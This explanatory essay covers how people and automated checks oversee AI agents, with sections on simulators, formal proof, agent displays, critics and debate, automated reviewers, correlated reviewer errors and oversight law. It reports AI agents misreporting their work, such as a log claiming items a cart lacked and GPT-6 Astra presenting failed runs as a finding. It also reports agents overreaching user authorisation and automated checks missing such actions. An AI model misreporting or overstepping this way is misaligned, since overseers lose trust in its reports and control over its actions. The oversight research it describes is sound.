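For AI agents, the simulator can be a language model. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2023) built ToolEmu, in which one model imitates tools such as email and banking while an agent uses them, so a bad action harms nobody. People judged that 68.8% of the failures this revealed would also be failures in the real world. The others were false alarms, and the figure doesn't cover dangers that the simulator never produced.

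Running a simulation more often does little about errors in its model. Suppose a hospital plans to move 300 patients to a new building in one day, and 1,000 simulated moves all go well. The chance of failure in the simulated world is then below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But suppose there is also a 2% chance that the model omits something important, such as lifts breaking down under constant use, and that the move would then fail half the time. The total risk could be as high as

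0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 1.3%.

A million successful runs would reduce the first part to almost nothing and leave the second at 1%.

The problem gets worse if the planner searches for the plan with the best simulated result, because some plans score well only through an error in the simulator. Joel Lehman and colleagues (2018) collected cases in which evolving programs exploited faults in simulated physics to move in ways that no real body could. If the hospital's simulator treats lifts as never full, the plan with the best score will probably send everyone by lift. Testing the plan in a second simulator that the planner never used could reveal the error. Moving three patients as a trial could also reveal it, and might provide more information about the lifts than another thousand simulated runs.

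### Proving a stated property

Formal checking replaces the prediction with a proof. A checker takes a precisely stated property and a proof of it, and either accepts or rejects the proof. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. Anyone who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement being proved and the definitions it relies on, even if the proof is very long and an AI wrote it.

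In December 2026, OpenAI released six AI-written papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's usual smooth structure. The papers contain two proofs that the conjecture is false. Morrison (2026), who helped develop the method behind one of the proofs, notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that only the other has a Lean version so far.

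GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem in a public build. That theorem establishes one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The six papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but Lean's acceptance of the central theorem doesn't extend to everything else in them.

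People must also confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) therefore begins by checking whether the Lean statement matches the standard conjecture, with no hidden extra assumptions. Mathematicians can do this fairly easily for a famous conjecture because they already agree on what it means.

It is harder for an ordinary plan, even a small one. Suppose the maker of the disk cleaner from the first section wants to guarantee that it never deletes the last copy of a file. If F is the set of files on the laptop and D is the list to be deleted, an engineer might write:

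for every file f in D, there is another file g in F with the same contents.

This looks right, and the proof may be flawless. But if the only two copies of a photo are both on the list, each one counts as the other's copy, and the program deletes both. The engineer should have written:

for every file f in D, there is a file g in F **but not in D** with the same contents.

Lean would accept a valid proof of either statement. Even the corrected statement allows the program to delete a copy that other software needs to be in a particular folder.

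Studies of ordinary software show both the value and the limits of formal proof. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. The few they found in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness, were in parts the proof did not cover. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems that run across several computers. Most came from wrong assumptions at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

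### Displaying what an agent did

Nobody has a formal definition of a good restaurant order or a sensible holiday booking, so a person usually checks such work by reading the agent's own record of its steps. Several research groups have tried to make that record easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

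In the first study, people used the existing display, which combines step descriptions, summaries and screenshots. They could edit the plan and take over the browser, but one of nine completed pizza orders was still wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve calculations of aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log.

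The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification listing what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They took almost nine minutes on average with the specification, compared with six and a half for the other two. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

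People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how the agent carried them out. The pilots who checked a finished route on a map of the whole country had a similar problem.

The third study tested a new display that combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The times and confidence ratings come directly from the paper, and the counts in the first two rows are inferred from its averages.

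| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which chance could easily explain, and the detection rate stayed at 54%. The time saved is also uncertain. People who missed an error felt surer of their answer, which was the clearest change, but with so few participants even this was only just statistically significant.

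A plausible cause of the false confidence is that the researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside it. The new display made the agent's account easier to read but no more accurate. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the display's benefit.

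The list of assumptions still seems worth keeping. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affects the ticket price, and only two of the twelve people in the first study noticed. A line such as "assumes you are not a Washington resident" would show reviewers something they might not think to check. However, the list can include only assumptions that the agent, or whoever writes the list, has recognised.

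### Explanations, critics and debate

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that when an AI explained its recommendations, people were more likely to accept them whether or not they were right, and the person and the AI together were no more accurate. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance under some conditions. Their participants solved mazes with an AI's help, and did better on hard mazes when the explanation made the answer much easier to check, for example by highlighting a path they could follow by eye.

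These results suggest that an explanation helps most when the reader can test it. A reader can see whether a highlighted path runs into a wall, but a paragraph on why a supplier is reliable mostly encourages agreement and offers little to check.

An AI critic lists possible flaws in a piece of work, and a person then checks them. In a 2022 study by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, people who read AI-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws in it. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a code critic that caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code.

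That critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer nonexistent ones. They therefore mainly reduced false rejections, and the same would be true of someone who reviews only the commands an automated check has flagged. This is useful, but the detection rate then depends on the critic.

Debate between AIs has helped human judges in at least one experiment. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories they had not read, while two models that had read them argued for opposite answers and quoted from the text. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. A program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some reliable evidence.

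Earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) used similar questions, but people wrote the arguments, one for each answer. Reading both arguments did not improve the judges' accuracy, but reading passages that people had selected from the text did. Google DeepMind's study of fact-checking similarly found that evidence helped human raters more than an AI's reasoning did.

It is unclear how far Khan's result applies to plans. The judges lacked a text that the debaters had, so a quotation could give them the information they were missing. A reviewer of an AI's plan for a chemical plant can usually read the whole plan but may not know enough chemistry to judge it, and quoting the plan won't supply that knowledge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker AI models as judges, found that debate helped when the judge lacked the text but had mixed results when the judge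 and debaters had the same information. Even a knowledgeable judge could face a long argument with one flaw that nobody can find, which is the problem prover-estimator debate is meant to solve.

Adding an AI's advice to a person's judgment can also do harm. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, as a reviewer does.

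### AI reviewers that replace the person

If people add little to a good automated check, a company may leave them out of the review. Anthropic's auto mode does so for most of its coding agent's actions, and OpenAI lists "auto-review" among the protections it normally deploys for users of its coding agent, Codex. An automated reviewer of this kind takes a proposed action and some context, then allows or refuses the action.

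In March 2026, Anthropic reported a test of its check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The check missed nine of them (17%) and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so the test left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

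The check works in two stages, and the first stage's results show the downside of a more cautious reviewer. The table applies both sets of rates to 100,000 actions, 100 of them overreaching, which is the same proportion as in the first section's example.

| | Overreaching actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, cautious first stage alone | 7 of 100 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
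| With a slower second look at what it blocks | 17 of 100 | 400 | 17% |

The second look makes the full check better at telling the two kinds of action apart, as well as less likely to block an action. Sensitivity rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 by the formula in the first section. Anthropic accepted ten more misses per hundred in exchange for about 8,000 fewer needless blocks.

Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the check, because a persuasive explanation could lead the check to approve something harmful. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the check did worse on the overreaching actions. This fits the research on human reviewers, who often accepted wrong answers because the reasoning sounded sensible.

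In the March report, Anthropic wrote that replacing careful manual approval with this check was "arguably a regression". Its later experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that few people are that careful when they approve commands during routine work.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer seems like an obvious remedy for a 17% miss rate, but its value depends on which plans it misses. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of harmful plans, and a plan goes ahead only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, both miss

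0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

If they miss exactly the same plans, the second reviewer catches nothing new and the figure stays at 20%. Between these cases, with a correlation *r* between their misses, it is

0.04 + *r* × 0.16,

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%. Two reviewers with complementary strengths could do even better than 4%. The price is more needless refusals. If each rejects 5% of acceptable plans and their errors are independent, together they reject almost 10%.

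The same reasoning applies to a planner and its reviewer. If both are copies of one model, or were trained on much the same text, a step that looked sensible to the planner will probably look sensible to the reviewer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes one such mistake, from a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

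Epoch's November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found a more general bias. Models preferred their own output to better human work, even though none of the six tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model with this bias might well choose its own plan over an engineer's safer one.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had already found this bias in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which tended to choose products and academic papers with AI-written descriptions over those with human-written ones. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

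Researchers disagree about why models favor their own work. Models might produce better work by the standards they use to judge it, or they might prefer a familiar style. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that the bias towards a model's own judgments, and those of related models, remains after researchers account for quality. It also reports that a model favors whichever identity it has been told is its own. If so, hiding who wrote a plan might remove part of the bias, but it would not help with mistakes that come from shared training.

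Using another company's model may help less than expected. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even across companies. Developers who choose the two best models may therefore get a pair that makes many of the same errors.

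Giving the second reviewer different evidence is probably more useful. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examines AI-generated research papers and concludes that one automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". A review that also covered the files behind the papers revealed three kinds of failure. In the Epoch experiment, a reviewer who saw only GPT-6 Astra's report would have had little reason to doubt its finding. With the logs, the reviewer could have seen that 22% of the runs had reached the output limit before giving an answer.

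## What the law counts as human oversight

General laws on AI and automated decisions often require a human reviewer but seldom require evidence that the reviewer catches errors. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed example. Article 14 lists what the people overseeing a *high-risk* system must be able to do. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

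According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The supplier has to deliver the system in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

1. understand its abilities and limits, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
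2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or override its output;
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt.

For instance, a recruiter using a program that ranks job applicants might need to know that it handles career breaks badly, and must be free to interview someone it ranked last.

The list covers three of the five conditions from the first section: information, competence and the power to refuse. It doesn't mention time, so a recruiter with 400 applications to review in an afternoon might have every ability on the list but no time to use them. It also doesn't limit the executor to what the reviewer approved. Article 14 doesn't generally require a gate, since for some systems it may be enough that a person monitors the output and can stop the machine.

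The wording on automation bias is weak. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the bias, but Skitka's experiment with students showed that awareness doesn't reliably prevent it.

Article 15 of the act requires the supplier to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the act doesn't require anyone to state how many of the system's errors the overseer catches.

The law does require a gate for one group of systems, those that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The second person may add little, because false matches tend to be people who look alike, and two officers comparing the same two photographs will often make the same mistake. National or EU law can also waive the second person in law enforcement, migration,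 border control and asylum on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate, and those fields probably account for much of the technology's use.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them.

| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
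| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

AI in machinery will follow the machinery regulation instead. The rules cover private companies' existing systems only if their design changes significantly after the start date. An employer that installs a ranking program in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying.

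One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and are still working on the others. The European Commission also has to issue guidelines that cover Article 14, among other articles. The standards or the guidelines could explain what "effectively" means, but until one of them does, a company has only the five abilities as a guide.

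### When a score is already the decision

EU data protection law restricts decisions that no person has really made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

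Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee merely clicks "approve". Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. These requirements are useful, but a reviewer can have both authority and competence and still approve everything.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

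The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to applicants, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

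In the first section's terms, the court treated the planner's proposal as the decision because the reviewer rarely departed from it. An outsider can check the records for this pattern. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and 10% of the others, the score clearly determines most of the decisions. With figures of 60% and 30%, its influence is much less clear, and the ruling sets no threshold.

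The ruling is about how much depends on the score, not how carefully anyone reviewed it. A conscientious loan officer who reads every file might also agree with the score 98% of the time, because it is usually right. So the records can show that a reviewer changes few decisions, but not whether the reviewer should have changed more.

### Rules that people cannot carry out

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some protect an official's freedom to override the algorithm, and others require the human contribution to be meaningful. Green argues that these policies share an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and reviews evidence suggesting that people mostly can't.

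Green's second and more serious criticism is that an oversight rule can do harm as well as waste effort. An agency that wants to use a dubious algorithm can point to the official who reviews its output, and the rule then makes the algorithm look acceptable without making it any better. When something goes wrong, the agency can also blame the official.

Green cites a case from Detroit, where police arrested a man in January 2020 for stealing watches. Face recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to a picture from a shop's security video. The document reporting the match carried a warning that it was only a lead and not sufficient grounds for an arrest. Detectives then showed a set of photos to a security contractor for the shop, who picked out the same man but had seen the thief only in that video. The man was innocent, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

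The chief had a point, since the detectives had ignored a written warning. But people had looked at the match at several stages, and none of them had any independent evidence against the man. In a 2024 settlement, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition match or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. That rule seems more promising than telling officers to be careful, because it requires evidence from another source, and a supervisor or a court can check whether the police had any.

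Green would replace trust in individual reviewers with a duty on institutions. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. This would shift the burden of proof to the agency from the affected person, who at present usually has to prove that the oversight failed.

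Green's proposal could be slow to carry out, and a small town council may be unable to run a study. The proposal also holds algorithms to a standard that many existing procedures would fail, since few agencies have measured how often their officials make mistakes without software. An agency that abandons a mediocre algorithm because it can't prove that its oversight works could end up making worse decisions.

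### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who takes the blame when automation fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault, and raised the possibility of charges against the driver. According to a preliminary report two months later, the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were switched off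 whenever Uber's software was driving.

The driver had been looking down for much of the time before the crash, and in its final report in 2019 the NTSB listed her distraction first among the causes. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine usually drives well. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

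Elish thinks the way authorities certify automation can produce this result. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. An AI supplier that gives users a stop button and a warning about automation bias could be in much the same position as the autopilot's maker.

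Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The display wrongly indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so technicians couldn't tell what had happened. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to become crumple zones after a highly publicised accident, when people look for an explanation before anyone has investigated the machine.

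### What a named approver adds

There are good reasons to require a human reviewer even where the detection rate is low. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because a machine can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. If a named official signs each refusal of a benefit, the applicant knows whom to ask for reasons, and a court has somebody to question. The signatures also create a record, so anybody who reads the log can see that the review wasn't real if one official approved 3,000 refusals in a day.

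A reviewer can also refuse for reasons that nobody thought to put in a test. Suppose a program stops a family's housing benefit because their savings are too high, but the savings are a charity's donation for a child's operation. The program applied the rule correctly, so a test of its accuracy would find no error. An official who hears the family's explanation can still hold back the decision or ask a superior whether the rule should apply. The GDPR's right to express one's point of view is partly for cases like this, and a detection rate would not measure its value.

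These arguments hold for a reviewer who has time to listen and real authority to refuse. They are much weaker for the Polish job centre advisors from the first section, some of whose managers discouraged or banned overrides. When someone in that position signs off on a decision, there is a person to blame, but the public learns very little about who controlled it. An employer that wants the benefits of a named approver has to give that person some control, and should probably be held responsible if it doesn't.

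### Human control in the politics of 2026

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (May 2026) wrote that keeping a human in the loop was quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States. This safeguard appears in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in new state legislation that requires human review. Spatola thinks the assumption behind it, that accountability survives as long as a person reviews the output, needs much closer scrutiny.

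On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

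"Control" in such statements is broader than review. It could mean approving plans in advance, being able to switch a system off, or refusing to build some systems at all. A country could accept the principle while meaning only one of these. That vagueness may make agreement easier, but it doesn't help an engineer decide where to put a safety gate.

Narrower laws can be more exact. Germany's traffic law, for example, lets a technical supervisor approve a driverless vehicle's manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it. But neither Article 14 nor the GDPR specifies what share of bad outputs a reviewer must stop. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A company may tell an auditor afterwards that whatever it did was the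 best possible option.

### A requirement that somebody could test

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes few resources, but a company can tick every box with a reviewer who catches nothing. The alternative is to measure the oversight itself. Overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, and whether they intervene and override decisions when they should.

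A legal rule based on the second approach might require reviewers to stop at least 80% of planted errors while rejecting no more than 5% of acceptable cases. To show with 95% confidence that they meet the 80% threshold, reviewers would have to catch at least 45 of 50 planted errors. The planted errors would also have to be about as rare as real ones, because people catch a much larger share of errors when errors are common. If one case in 100 contains an error, the test needs 5,000 cases. At five minutes each, that is about 417 hours, or roughly a week for each of ten reviewers.

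A bank could spread those cases through its ordinary work, as airport screening software adds images of fake weapons to scans of real bags, but it would have to remove the planted cases before anyone acted on them. A clinic with two physicists could hardly collect that many cases. A group's average can also hide large differences between reviewers, as it did among the physicists who checked radiotherapy margins. The rule would therefore need to cover individual reviewers too, which would require even more cases.

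Langer and colleagues also note that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after the software or the staff change. They add that designing a test properly takes people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, whom small companies rarely employ. They suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by starting with a checklist and running a study where its results are unclear. It might be better to decide whether to run a study based on the stakes, since a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong about whether the reviewer catches anything.

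The hardest cases are when people disagree about what counts as an error. A researcher can plant a wrong income in a loan application and count how many reviewers notice it, but planting an unfair rejection in a pile of job applications requires a definition of fairness, and several reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose a program rejects equally qualified men and women at the same rate, but invites fewer women overall because fewer of the women who applied have the required licence. One reviewer might see discrimination and another a correct result. A legislator or a court has to decide which reviewer is right before anyone can measure whether reviewers catch unfair decisions.
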